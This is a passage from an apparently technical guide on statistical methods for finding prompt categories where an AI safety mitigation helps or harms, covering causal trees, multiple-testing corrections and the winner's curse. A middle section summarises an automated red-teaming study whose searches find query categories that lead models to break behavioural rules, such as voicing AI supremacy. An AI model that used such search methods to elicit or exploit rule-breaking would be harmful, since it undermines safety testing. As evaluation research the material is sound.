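The gain is the squared difference between the two effects, multiplied by N₁N₂/N, where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the parts. The rule therefore favours large differences but gives less weight to those that involve only a few prompts.

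Chance alone always produces some gain. If the effect were the same for every kind of prompt, an arbitrary split would still gain about 0.19 on average, which is the variance of the paired differences. The best of 100 unrelated splits would typically gain about 1.4. Athey and Imbens note that adding splits always improves a tree's fit to the data used to build it, even when the added splits make its predictions worse on new data. Researchers usually penalize each split and set the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly building a tree on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

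A tree can also miss a real difference because the algorithm evaluates one split at a time. Suppose half of the prompts are in English, and half of the prompts in each language group ask for fiction. The effect is 15 points for fiction in English and for plain requests in other languages, and −5 points for the other two combinations. The average effect is then 5 points for English prompts, prompts in other languages, fiction and plain requests alike. Splitting first by language or by fiction shows no difference in average effect, so the algorithm may stop before it reaches the combinations. A search through all pairs of conditions would compare the combinations directly.

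### Why trees are simpler for prompts

Athey and Imbens designed their method for experiments such as drug trials, in which nobody can observe the effect on any one person. Ordinary cross-validation would require comparing a tree's predictions with those effects, so they had to work out another way to estimate the tree's error.

With prompts, the researcher sees each prompt's outcome with and without the mitigation, and so can use standard regression-tree software to predict the paired difference from the features. The researcher can then use ordinary cross-validation to check those predictions against paired differences from other prompts. The treated and untreated groups also can't differ in the kinds of prompt they contain, because every prompt is in both. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the noise in the paired differences, which makes real splits easier to find.

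### Honest estimation

Using the same prompts to choose the splits and to estimate the effects usually makes the estimates too extreme. Athey and Imbens explain this with a rule that splits the data only when the observed difference between two parts exceeds a threshold. Among the splits that pass, the observed difference tends to be larger than the true one.

Each half of the invented test has 1,000 prompts. If a researcher splits one half arbitrarily into two groups of 500, the difference between the effects in the two groups has a standard error of 2.7 points. Suppose the true difference is zero and the rule requires the first group's effect to exceed the second's by at least 5 points. About 3% of arbitrary splits would pass, with an average observed difference of 6.1 points. On the other half, the same splits would have an average difference of zero.

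Athey and Imbens call a tree honest if one part of the data determines the splits and a separate part supplies the estimates. For prompts, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompts at random, keeping all prompts from the same template together.
2. Build the tree on one part, including any cross-validation, and write down the rule for each leaf.
3. Apply those rules to the other part and calculate each leaf's effect and standard error there.

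The part used in the second step is called the discovery set. Splitting prompts from the same template between the two parts would undermine the method, because rewordings of one request would appear in both and could repeat the same chance result.

Honest estimation also changes how the algorithm should choose splits. Since new data will correct exaggerated effects, the remaining concern is that small leaves will give imprecise estimates. Athey and Imbens add a penalty for this. When the two parts are the same size and every prompt has a paired difference, their score becomes

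sum of N × τ̂² − 2 × sum of s²

where s² is the variance of the paired differences in each leaf, and both sums run over all leaves. In the example above, splitting the prompts into two groups of 500 gains 0.1 but adds about 0.4 to the penalty, so the algorithm rejects it. The split into 900 and 100 gains 8.1 and adds about 0.8.

Estimating effects on only half the prompts makes the estimates less precise. A category with 5% of the 2,000 prompts has 100 prompts, but only about 50 are in the half used for estimation, so its standard error rises from 4.3 to 6.1 points. In simulations by Athey and Imbens, confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true effect about as often as they should, and removing the bias made up for at least part of the lost precision. A developer can often avoid the loss by using all the original prompts to find the categories and writing new ones to estimate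 the effects.

Even with honest estimation, a tree can report an accurate average for a leaf that pools prompts with very different effects. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves that the largest error of an honestly estimated tree can, in the worst case, shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. By comparison, the standard error for a category named in advance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The paper traces the problem to choosing splits one at a time for their immediate gain. A researcher who looks at all the leaves and reports only the most extreme one is also using the estimation data to select a category.

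### Forests and sorted groups

A small change in the data can change a tree's first split and every split below it. A causal forest, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed in a 2018 paper, reduces this instability by averaging many honest trees, each built on a random part of the data. It predicts an effect for every prompt but doesn't produce a short list of rules as a single tree does.

A researcher can turn those predictions into categories by grouping prompts with similar predicted effects. Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors developed a method for this that works with any predictor, not just a forest. The researcher trains the predictor on a random half of the data, predicts an effect for every prompt in the other half, and sorts those prompts by predicted effect into groups, such as fifths. The average paired difference in each group estimates the effect there. The researcher repeats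 the process with many random divisions and reports the median estimates, so that the result depends less on any one division.

The researcher has to sort the prompts by their predicted effects. Sorting by the paired differences would put only prompts that improved in the top group and all the prompts that got worse in the bottom group, even if the mitigation did nothing.

Suppose a predictor correctly identifies the two categories in the invented test where the effect is −22 points. They make up 100 of the 1,000 prompts used for estimation. The bottom fifth has 200 prompts, so it also includes 100 with an effect of 8 points. Its average effect is −7, with a standard error of 3.9, while the other four fifths average 8. The gap of 15 points is about 3.6 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the effect varies. But −7 is less than two standard errors from zero, so this result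 would not establish that the mitigation harms the bottom fifth. Sorting into tenths would isolate the harmed prompts but leave only 100 prompts in each group.

A group such as "prompts with a predicted effect below zero" meets the requirement to use only the prompt. But León and Anderson point out that its membership rule is the fitted model, so membership doesn't show what kind of prompt it is. They use forests to suggest readable rules with explicit cut-offs, then rank those rules by the effect they will report. A researcher studying prompts could compare those with the lowest predicted effects to the rest on language, length and topic, then test a rule based on the clearest difference.

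### Describing categories in words

A language model can propose categories that nobody has coded as features, such as "asks for advice on behalf of a friend". The simplest way is to show it some prompts where the mitigation helped and some where it made things worse, and ask how the two groups differ. But the model can process only a limited number of examples at once, and it may suggest a category that sounds plausible but explains little of the difference in effect.

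Movva and colleagues developed a method called HypotheSAEs that leaves the language model a smaller role. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct each text's embedding from a small number of active features. Many of those features turn out to correspond to recognizable concepts. The method has three steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the texts, without using the outcomes. The networks in the study had on the order of 1,000 features.
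2. Use a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and adjust the penalty until the required number of features remains.
3. Show a language model texts that activate a selected feature strongly and weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Generate three descriptions and keep the one that best matches the feature on other examples.

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on three collections of text: headlines with their click rates, restaurant reviews with their ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's internal features. HypoGeniC prompts a language model for explanations and revises them using examples where they predicted the wrong outcome. Each method proposed 20 concepts per collection, and a language model labelled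 held-out texts for those concepts. The table shows how many concepts significantly predicted the outcome in a regression that included all 20, after a correction for 20 tests.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Time and cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
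| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found, among other patterns, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks and headlines asking the reader a question got fewer. HypoGeniC's best predictors of a restaurant's rating included disappointment with the overall experience, which almost restates the rating. A language model searching for unsafe prompts could make the same mistake by proposing the category "requests likely to produce a harmful answer".

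None of these tests involved a mitigation. To adapt the method, a researcher would use the paired difference as the outcome in the second step. Fewer concepts would probably remain, because differences between effects are much harder to detect than effects. A safety test with 2,000 prompts might be too small to train a good autoencoder. But training doesn't require outcome data, so the researcher could use a much larger collection of ordinary prompts.

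*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that the second step can select features after controlling for variables the researcher names. A researcher who already knew that a mitigation worked better in English could use this to look for differences that language doesn't explain.

### When the description doesn't match the feature

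A description may fit the selected feature imperfectly, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. They measure how well a feature predicts an outcome by the gap between the average outcome with the feature and without it. If the outcome runs from 0 to 1, replacing the feature with its description can change this gap by at most

δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts without the feature or without the concept)

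Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. If both are 90%, the feature is inactive in 95% of texts, and the concept is absent from 95% of texts, then δ is 0.105. If the feature's gap is 20 points, its description's gap must then be at least 9.5 points.

The guarantee is weaker for a mitigation because a paired difference runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the possible change to 21 points. In the worst case, a gap of 20 points could disappear completely, which is a good reason to calculate the effect again using the description. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts, notes that researchers can label texts for a concept directly once they have identified it.

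Labelling mistakes usually make the effect in a category look closer to the average effect. If the true effect is −22 points in a category and 8 points elsewhere, and a fifth of the prompts that the labeller puts in the category don't belong there, the measured effect will be about −16 points.

### Abstractive red-teaming

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of prompts in which a model often breaks a rule about how it should behave, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." Fixed test sets can miss rare failures, and methods that optimize the wording of one prompt tend to find text that no real user would type. A category such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles" covers many prompts that people might send.

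The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from public data and had a language model describe ten attributes of each. They used this data to train one model that writes categories and another that writes queries belonging to a category. To score a category, they generated 16 queries and collected one answer to each from the model under test. A reward model trained to rate how badly an answer breaks the rule scored the answers, and the researchers averaged those scores. A filter could give the lowest score to queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, to focus the search on innocent-looking ones.

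Two search algorithms did better than random sampling in every setting, with 102,400 queries per search. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce higher-scoring categories. Query-Category Iteration keeps the five worst cases found so far, asks a language model what their queries have in common, and generates new queries from that description, from parts of it, and from random categories. For a rule against threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy, the best category found for Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 with random sampling, 11.7 with Category-Level RL and 10.9 with Query-Category Iteration. These scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within one rule.

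The searches covered seven models and 12 rules, and found failures that a harm list would be unlikely to include:

- GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal weapons when users asked for lists of prison survival items.
- Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood in China when users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku often described migrants as a problem when users asked in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints.

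The model did this on about 29% of queries in the Paris category. Changing any one attribute, such as the language or the city, lowered the rate. Rahn and colleagues also report that questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims about AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Neither language nor topic alone would describe these failures well.

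A search for high scores can also produce categories that are too narrow to be useful. In a search for abusive answers, Category-Level RL found a category with more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and a particular closing word. Query-Category Iteration limits the number of attributes, so its categories are usually more general, though their scores tend to be slightly lower.

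Abstractive red-teaming finds where a model fails, not where a mitigation changes the failure rate. It would rank a category with 60% unsafe answers both with and without the mitigation near the top, even though the mitigation has no effect there, and it would rank a category where the mitigation raised the rate from 2% to 12% far lower.

A researcher would have to collect answers with and without the mitigation and score each category by the difference. Pope and co-authors have built a pipeline that looks for the side effects of changing a model. Sixteen prompts would be too few to compare categories reliably, because at the variance in the invented test, their average paired difference would have a standard error of 10.8 points. A search through thousands of categories would therefore mostly pick out differences due to chance.

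### Fixed and regenerated candidate families

The candidate family is the full list of categories that a search could have reported. Researchers need this list to judge how surprising the best result is. León and Anderson emphasize the difference between a family fixed in advance and one that each search regenerates.

The list of up to 136 rules is fixed because it depends only on the features and the cut points. The same list is evaluated each time the data are resampled to study how the search behaves. A harm taxonomy is also fixed, as are clusters that a researcher computes and saves before looking at any outcomes. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder already trained on an outside collection of text, so the outcomes under study did not influence the list of concepts.

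A language model that is shown which prompts improved may propose an entirely different list of categories if it is given another sample. It might propose "requests written as fiction" from one set of 2,000 prompts and "legal questions with a deadline" from another. If a researcher resamples the data but keeps the first list, the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty about which categories the model would have proposed. León and Anderson describe such a result as conditional on the list.

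A tree's candidate family includes every split it compared, not just its leaves. A tree with six leaves may have compared thousands of splits, and a chance result in any of them could have changed the outcome. León and Anderson similarly argue that when a search discards unpromising categories before selecting the best one, the family includes the discarded categories.

A researcher can get a fixed family of categories from a language model by showing it prompts without outcomes, asking for 200 category descriptions, and saving the list before calculating any effects. If the model needs to see outcomes to make useful suggestions, the researcher can show it outcomes from the discovery set only and save the list before testing the categories on other prompts.

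## Testing many categories at once

The more categories a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one will stand out by chance. Suppose a mitigation has the same effect on every kind of prompt. A researcher tests whether the effect in each of 20 categories differs from the effect on all other prompts, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 tests, it is 99.4%.

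Drug regulators also warn that running more tests raises the chance of a false claim. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), a European guideline, gives an example in which testing five subgroups for a benefit, each at the 2.5% significance level, carries a 12% chance of at least one false claim. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a US guideline, puts the chance at 22% for ten independent outcomes. Testing 20 prompt categories for harm in the same way would raise it to 40%.

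### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. In the example, it was 64%. A correction can hold it at 5% however many categories are tested. Such a correction suits a researcher who plans to state every finding as fact, such as in a document that tells customers where not to rely on the mitigation.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the declared findings. It suits a researcher who is listing categories to study further and can accept a few wrong entries. If no category really differs, every finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, as *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* explains. If some categories do differ, the false discovery rate is less strict, because it allows a few false positives if there are enough true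 ones.

A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many repetitions of a study, counting those that find nothing as zero, so the share of false findings in a particular list can differ from 5%. If no category differs, about 5% of repetitions will still produce findings, and all of those findings will be false. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have consistent preferences, comes close to reading the rate as the share of false findings in a particular list when it treats it as a guarantee about the number of results declared.

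### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose the 20 tests give p-values of 0.0008, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03, with the other 15 above 0.1. Five results are below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one on average. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 attempts, so some of the differences are probably real. The corrections help decide which ones to declare, by comparing each p-value with a stricter threshold:

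| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.0025, as the threshold for every test. Only the smallest p-value passes. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less even if the tests are related.

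Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can be relaxed because, if the first finding is correct, only 19 categories remain in which a false positive could occur. If the first finding is wrong, the family already contains an error, and another would not raise the family-wise rate. Holm's method never keeps fewer findings than Bonferroni's. Here it also keeps only one, because the second-smallest p-value, 0.004, is above 0.0026.

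The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold equal to its rank multiplied by 0.05/20. The largest p-value that passes is declared significant, along with every smaller one. Here the largest to pass is 0.006, so the method keeps three findings.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the researcher can compare directly with 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If a later result gets a smaller adjusted value, the earlier one takes that value too. The five p-values become 0.016, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.12.

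All three methods make real differences harder to detect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models multiplies the required sample by about 2.1. The same calculation gives 1.9 for 20 categories, so detecting a 5-point difference between one of them and the rest would take about 23,600 prompts in the invented test, up from 12,393.

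The choice of correction method often matters less than the sample size. In simulated evaluations with yes-or-no scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the chance of detecting a true effect was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 26.0% with Benjamini-Hochberg. With only 15 items, Bonferroni and Holm produced false positives in 0.2% of simulations, far below the intended 5%. Small samples of yes-or-no scores can give only a few possible p-values, so a very small p-value may be impossible to reach. McNemar's test needs at least six changed labels to give a p-value below 0.05, and at least ten to give one below 0.0025.

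### When categories overlap

Many searches produce categories that share prompts, such as "fiction", "fiction over 200 words" and "fiction not in English". Their results tend to be correlated, so 20 such tests give fewer separate chances of a false positive than 20 independent tests. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are still valid but are stricter than necessary.

Benjamini-Hochberg works for independent tests and for tests that are positively related in a certain technical sense. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, which screened 32 pairs of drugs and side effects, relies on the tests being positively related, because its four drugs share a comparison group and patients who fall often also have fractures. None of its results passed, even under this assumption. Prompt categories may not meet the condition, since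 a high effect in one category lowers the average of "the rest" for some categories and raises it for others. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any relationship between tests, but it would keep no findings from the list above.

A maximum-statistic permutation test takes the actual overlap into account. To apply it to prompt categories, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. For each category, calculate the difference between its effect and the effect on other prompts, and divide by the standard error. Ignore the signs.
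2. Shuffle the paired differences among the prompts at random, leaving each prompt in all of its categories. Recalculate every category's result and record the largest.
3. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. For each real result, find the share of shuffles in which the largest value was at least as high. That share is the corrected p-value.

Shuffling breaks any link between the effect and the categories but keeps the overlap among the categories. If the 20 categories share no prompts, a result has to be about 3 standard errors from zero to pass, which is roughly the Bonferroni threshold. If all 20 contain the same prompts, about 2 is enough, because there is only one test. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher has to keep each template's prompts together when shuffling. If an algorithm used the outcomes to choose the categories, the researcher has to rerun the whole search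 in every shuffle.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this kind of test to a search inside the language model Mistral-7B. The study examined whether the model represents demographic groups as similar when they give similar answers to real surveys. It measured this correlation at 1,089 locations, including 1,024 attention heads, which are small components that move information between words. It looked for the best location for each of six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party.

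Robbani shuffled the group labels repeatedly and found the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads in each shuffle. The 95th percentile of these highest correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. For some attributes, a correlation of 0.4 would therefore fail the test if it were the highest of the 1,024, although it might be convincing at a head chosen beforehand. The highest correlations with the real labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, and all six passed the test, with corrected p-values from below 0.0005 to 0.0155.

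### Testing in a fixed order

A researcher can run each test at the full 5%, instead of dividing the 5% among the tests, by fixing the order of the tests in advance. EMEA allows this for outcomes ranked by importance. Once a test fails, the researcher can make no claim about that outcome or any later one. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%, because the first test with no real effect behind it has a 5% chance of a false positive, and testing stops if its result is not significant.

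With prompts, the order might run from broad harm types to narrow ones. Suppose the p-values are 0.01 for fraud, 0.03 for investment fraud, 0.20 for investment fraud aimed at pensioners, and 0.001 for fake investment websites aimed at pensioners. Testing stops at the third category, so the researcher can claim a difference for fraud and investment fraud but not for fake websites, even though that p-value is the smallest. Moving fake websites to the front after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of fixing the order in advance.

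A researcher could cover several broad types by giving each an equal share of the 5%. With four types, every test would use a threshold of 0.0125, and a failure in one type would not stop testing in the others.

Starting with broad types works badly when effects within them go in opposite directions. If a mitigation has an effect of 15 points on half of the fraud prompts and −5 on the other half, its overall effect on fraud is 5 points. If its effect on all other prompts is also 5, the first test will probably find no difference, and the researcher will never test the narrow category where the mitigation does harm. A researcher who suspects harm in a particular narrow category should test that category first.

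### What counts as part of the family

The number of tests is often larger than the number of categories. A researcher who examines 20 categories in three models, using two judges and two outcomes (unsafe answers and over-refusal), can run 240 tests. If there were no real differences, about 12 of them would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0002.

A test belongs in the family if the researcher would have reported it as a finding had it been significant. This includes abandoned analyses. Someone who sorts prompts by length, finds nothing, and then sorts them by topic has had two chances of a false positive. Trying different wordings of the judge's instructions can also add tests to the family. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used 12 wordings with the same judge model and found that the wording substantially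 changed how many answers were judged harmful.

Using several judges doesn't inflate the error rate if the researcher requires all of them to agree. EMEA makes the same point about trials that must succeed on every main outcome, because researchers can't pick the most favourable one. It also doesn't require a correction for multiple testing in analyses that only check whether the main result holds under other analysis choices. Gringras published one such check alongside his preregistered analysis, a specification curve, which shows how the main result changes under different choices.

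Researchers should set a family's boundaries before seeing any p-values, because the boundaries affect the result. If a researcher split the list of 20 into four families of five, the Bonferroni threshold in each would be 0.01, and three findings would pass instead of one. But the chance of at least one false positive would rise from about 5% to as much as 19%. Researchers could also manipulate Benjamini-Hochberg by adding tests that are sure to succeed. If they added 20 such tests to the original list, all five results below 0.05 would pass, because their ranks would be higher.

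*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. The 16 tests behind its main claims form one family, and 24 checks on a claim it has already tested form another. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, corrects for 18 planned comparisons, 16 of which pass. It also reports uncorrected differences between subject areas and labels them exploratory, which is reasonable as long as nobody later cites them as findings.

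Researchers also disagree about when tests should be corrected as a group. Parker and Weir (2020) argue in *Non-adjustment for multiple testing in multi-arm trials of distinct treatments* that a simple trial of several different treatments should not, by default, correct for the number of treatments. By the same argument, a researcher who tests a filter and an unrelated system prompt on the same prompts could treat them as two studies. The argument is weaker when a researcher tests one mitigation on 20 categories of prompts and intends to report whichever category stands out.

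An experiment by Robbani shows how much the choice of a family of tests can affect a p-value. Robbani changed the model's activations at each of its 32 layers in turn and measured whether the answers moved towards those of another demographic group. For groups defined by race and political ideology, layer 11 had the strongest effect. Robbani had already singled out this layer in an earlier analysis. Its p-value is 0.002 when it is tested alone and 0.066 when the test accounts for its being the best of 32 layers.

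### What correction leaves unchanged

These corrections change which results count as significant, but they don't change the estimates. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* points this out in defence of one of its results, but the same fact means that an exaggerated estimate stays exaggerated. If the estimated effect for the top category in the invented test is 13 points mainly because of luck, it is still 13 points after correction.

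A stricter significance threshold can increase the exaggeration among the results that pass. Suppose the true effect in a category of 100 prompts is 8 points and the standard error is 4.3. To differ significantly from zero, the estimate has to be at least 8.4 points without correction and at least 13 points with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. An estimate that passes the corrected threshold is therefore at least 5 points too large.

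In Robbani's search, the best location for race and religion had a correlation of 0.45 and passed the permutation test, with a corrected p-value of 0.0155. When Robbani chose locations using part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, it fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. The same pair failed the permutation test in all three versions of a second model. The low p-value was evidence against pure chance, but it didn't guarantee that the correlation was as strong as it looked or that it would appear elsewhere.

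### The dispute over harm signals

Correcting for multiple tests makes false claims of benefit less likely but real harms easier to miss. A category where a mitigation backfires may contain only a few prompts, and if the result doesn't meet the corrected significance threshold, a developer may wrongly treat the category as safe.

Drug trials have the same problem with side effects. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* describes a trial in which 16.7% of patients on a drug and 21.8% on placebo had an adverse event, and the investigators reported no significant increase. But with 171 patients, the test had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and the confidence interval included an increase of nearly 7 percentage points. Correcting for multiple tests would have made detection even less likely.

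EMEA calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when researchers use many tests to flag possible risks. It argues that a large difference in a serious side effect is concerning whatever its p-value. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, says a draft revision kept this position because regulators want evidence that harm is absent, which a failure to prove harm doesn't provide. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis* reports that *The New England Journal of Medicine* also doesn't require correction for harms, and that its editors accept a false-positive rate above 5% in these tests.

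Researchers can't avoid the problem by listing every possible harm in advance. Evans (2011), in *Adverse effects*, notes that such lists are rarely complete because new side effects may surprise the investigators. The unexpected prompt categories that a search is meant to find are similarly hard to list in advance.

The case for correction is that false alarms also do damage. A developer who acts on every uncorrected result might remove a useful filter or retrain a model to fix a problem that doesn't exist. People may also stop taking warnings seriously if most turn out to be false. And there is no obvious reason to exempt formal claims about harm from the usual standard. The FDA guideline applies its rules on multiple tests to safety outcomes that a trial formally tests, but doesn't cover other safety analyses.

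Suppose a mitigation raises the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points in one category of 100 prompts and has no effect in 19 other categories. The standard error in the harmed category is 5 percentage points. The researcher flags a category if the estimated effect is harmful and its two-sided p-value is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Chance of flagging the harmed category | Expected false alarms among the other 19 |
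|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 (Bonferroni) | 15% | 0.02 |
| 0.05 (no correction) | 52% | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 76% | 1.9 |

The Bonferroni correction would miss the harm in 85% of tests. A threshold of 0.20 would usually catch it, but would also produce about two false alarms.

de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, acknowledge both problems and recommend treating such results as signals. A signal marks a possible harm for further analysis without concluding that it is real. Their review found 18 methods that use groups of related side effects to detect signals, so that several similar events can be considered together. Seven of them correct p-values, mostly by controlling the false discovery rate, and the other 11 use Bayesian models to estimate the effects.

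This approach suits prompts particularly well because a developer can easily retest two false alarms on fresh prompts. A loose threshold such as 0.20 is therefore sensible for triggering a retest, but a claim that the mitigation does harm should meet a strict one. The researcher should set both thresholds before seeing the results, since a developer might otherwise demand strict correction only for unwelcome findings. For the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, even a weak signal may justify a retest. A threshold of 0.20 still misses the harmed category in the example about a quarter of the time, so the approach doesn't guarantee safety.

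### Reading a category result from a Bengali benchmark

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) reports what seem to be strong effects in opposite directions. Its benchmark has 879 harmful prompts in Bengali and English about 17 categories of harm in Bangladesh. A native speaker wrote 309, and a language model generated the other 570, which native speakers then reviewed. The researchers tested 18 models on the prompts. They compared the 501 prompts that mention a real incident, for example by naming a person, place or event, with prompts that describe the same kind of harm in general terms.

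The study measures the effect of naming an incident in a prompt rather than the effect of a mitigation, but the statistical question is the same. On average, naming an incident raised the share of partly or fully harmful answers by 0.8 percentage points, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 1.00. The paper reports significant increases in six categories, including 29.4 points for communal violence and 12.9 for trafficking. It also reports significant decreases in four, including 16.3 points for burns and acid attacks and 16.2 for adding the preservative formalin to food.

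The paper states that these category results hold after Holm correction for multiple tests, which is better than reporting ten uncorrected results. But it doesn't give the number of tests in the family or the p-value and confidence interval for each category. It gives much more detail on its main comparisons, which are between writing styles and come from a separate family of six tests.

The small number of prompts is another reason for caution. The category for burns and acid attacks has 52 prompts, and 90% of them name an incident, which leaves about five that don't. The benchmark presents each underlying request in up to five versions, so those five prompts could all be versions of one request. If the family consisted of the 17 categories, a 16.3-point decrease would need a standard error of about 6 points or less to pass. That is hard to achieve with five prompts unless they all get similar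 results. It would be much easier if the analysis treated the 18 models' answers to each prompt as independent, giving 90 observations instead of five, but this would probably understate the standard error. The paper calls the comparison paired but doesn't explain how prompts that name an incident were matched with prompts that don't.

Islam and colleagues suggest that naming a real incident makes harmful answers more likely for organized or systemic harms, because the request then sounds like an investigation, and less likely for harms centred on victims. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and some of the results don't fit it well. Requests about adding formalin to food, a widespread trade practice with no single victim, had one of the largest decreases in harmful answers. A fairer test would use one set of requests in each category, with every request written both with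 and without a real incident, and count each request as one observation.

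## Why the selected category's effect is overstated, and how to correct it

The category with the largest measured effect usually ranks first partly by luck, so its measured effect tends to be larger than its true one. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Corrections for multiple tests don't reduce it because they don't change the estimates. Other methods reduce it using only the data from the original search.

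### The best and worst of 20 equal categories

Suppose the mitigation in the invented test has a true effect of exactly 5 points in each of the 20 categories. With 100 prompts per category, each measured effect is 5 points plus a random error, and the standard error is 4.33 points. The measured effect in a category chosen beforehand is as likely to be too high as too low, but a researcher who reports the highest of the 20 effects is reporting the one with the most positive error.

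The normal distribution gives the expected size of that error. If someone draws 20 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will average 1.87 and the smallest −1.87. The expected results are therefore

highest category: 5 + 1.87 × 4.33 ≈ 13 points

lowest category: 5 − 1.87 × 4.33 ≈ −3 points

A mitigation that works equally well in all 20 categories seems to excel in one and do harm in another, where its measured effect is 16 points lower. The second-highest category averages 11 points, so in a table that ranks all the categories, the first and last rows are not the only exaggerated ones.

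The usual 95% confidence interval is also misleading for the top category. It contains the true effect only if the largest of the 20 errors is below 1.96 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.975²⁰, or 60%. For the best of 100 categories, the probability is 8%.

These figures apply when every category has the same true effect. If one category were far better than the others, it would come first in nearly every repetition of the test, so its estimate would be almost unbiased. The winner's curse is worst when several categories have nearly equal true effects.

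### How the number and size of categories change the bias

The table shows how much the top category's effect is overstated on average when all categories have the same true effect and the same size, and 19% of labels change, as in the invented test.

| Number of categories | 50 prompts each | 100 prompts each | 400 prompts each | 1,600 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
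| 20 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 14.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Quadrupling the number of prompts per category halves the bias. Adding categories of the same size increases it slowly, and searching 1,000 instead of 20 less than doubles it. But splitting a fixed set of prompts into more categories also makes each one smaller, so the bias grows faster. With 2,000 prompts, the top category's effect is overstated by 2.5 points if there are 5 categories and by about 13 if there are 40.

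The table also assumes that the categories share no prompts. The estimated effects of overlapping categories tend to be too high or too low together, so the effect of the best of 100 overlapping categories is less overstated than that of the best of 100 separate ones.

When categories differ in size, the small ones tend to have both the largest and the smallest estimated effects. If ten categories had 50 prompts each and ten had 150, and the true effects were all equal, a small category would have the largest estimate about 84% of the time. León and Anderson note the same tendency in clinical trials, where a search for the largest effect tends to select the smallest groups it is allowed to report. In their own analyses, they considered only groups with at least 60 patients and at least 10 events, such as relapses, among both the treated and the untreated patients.

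### Prompts chosen because the model failed on them

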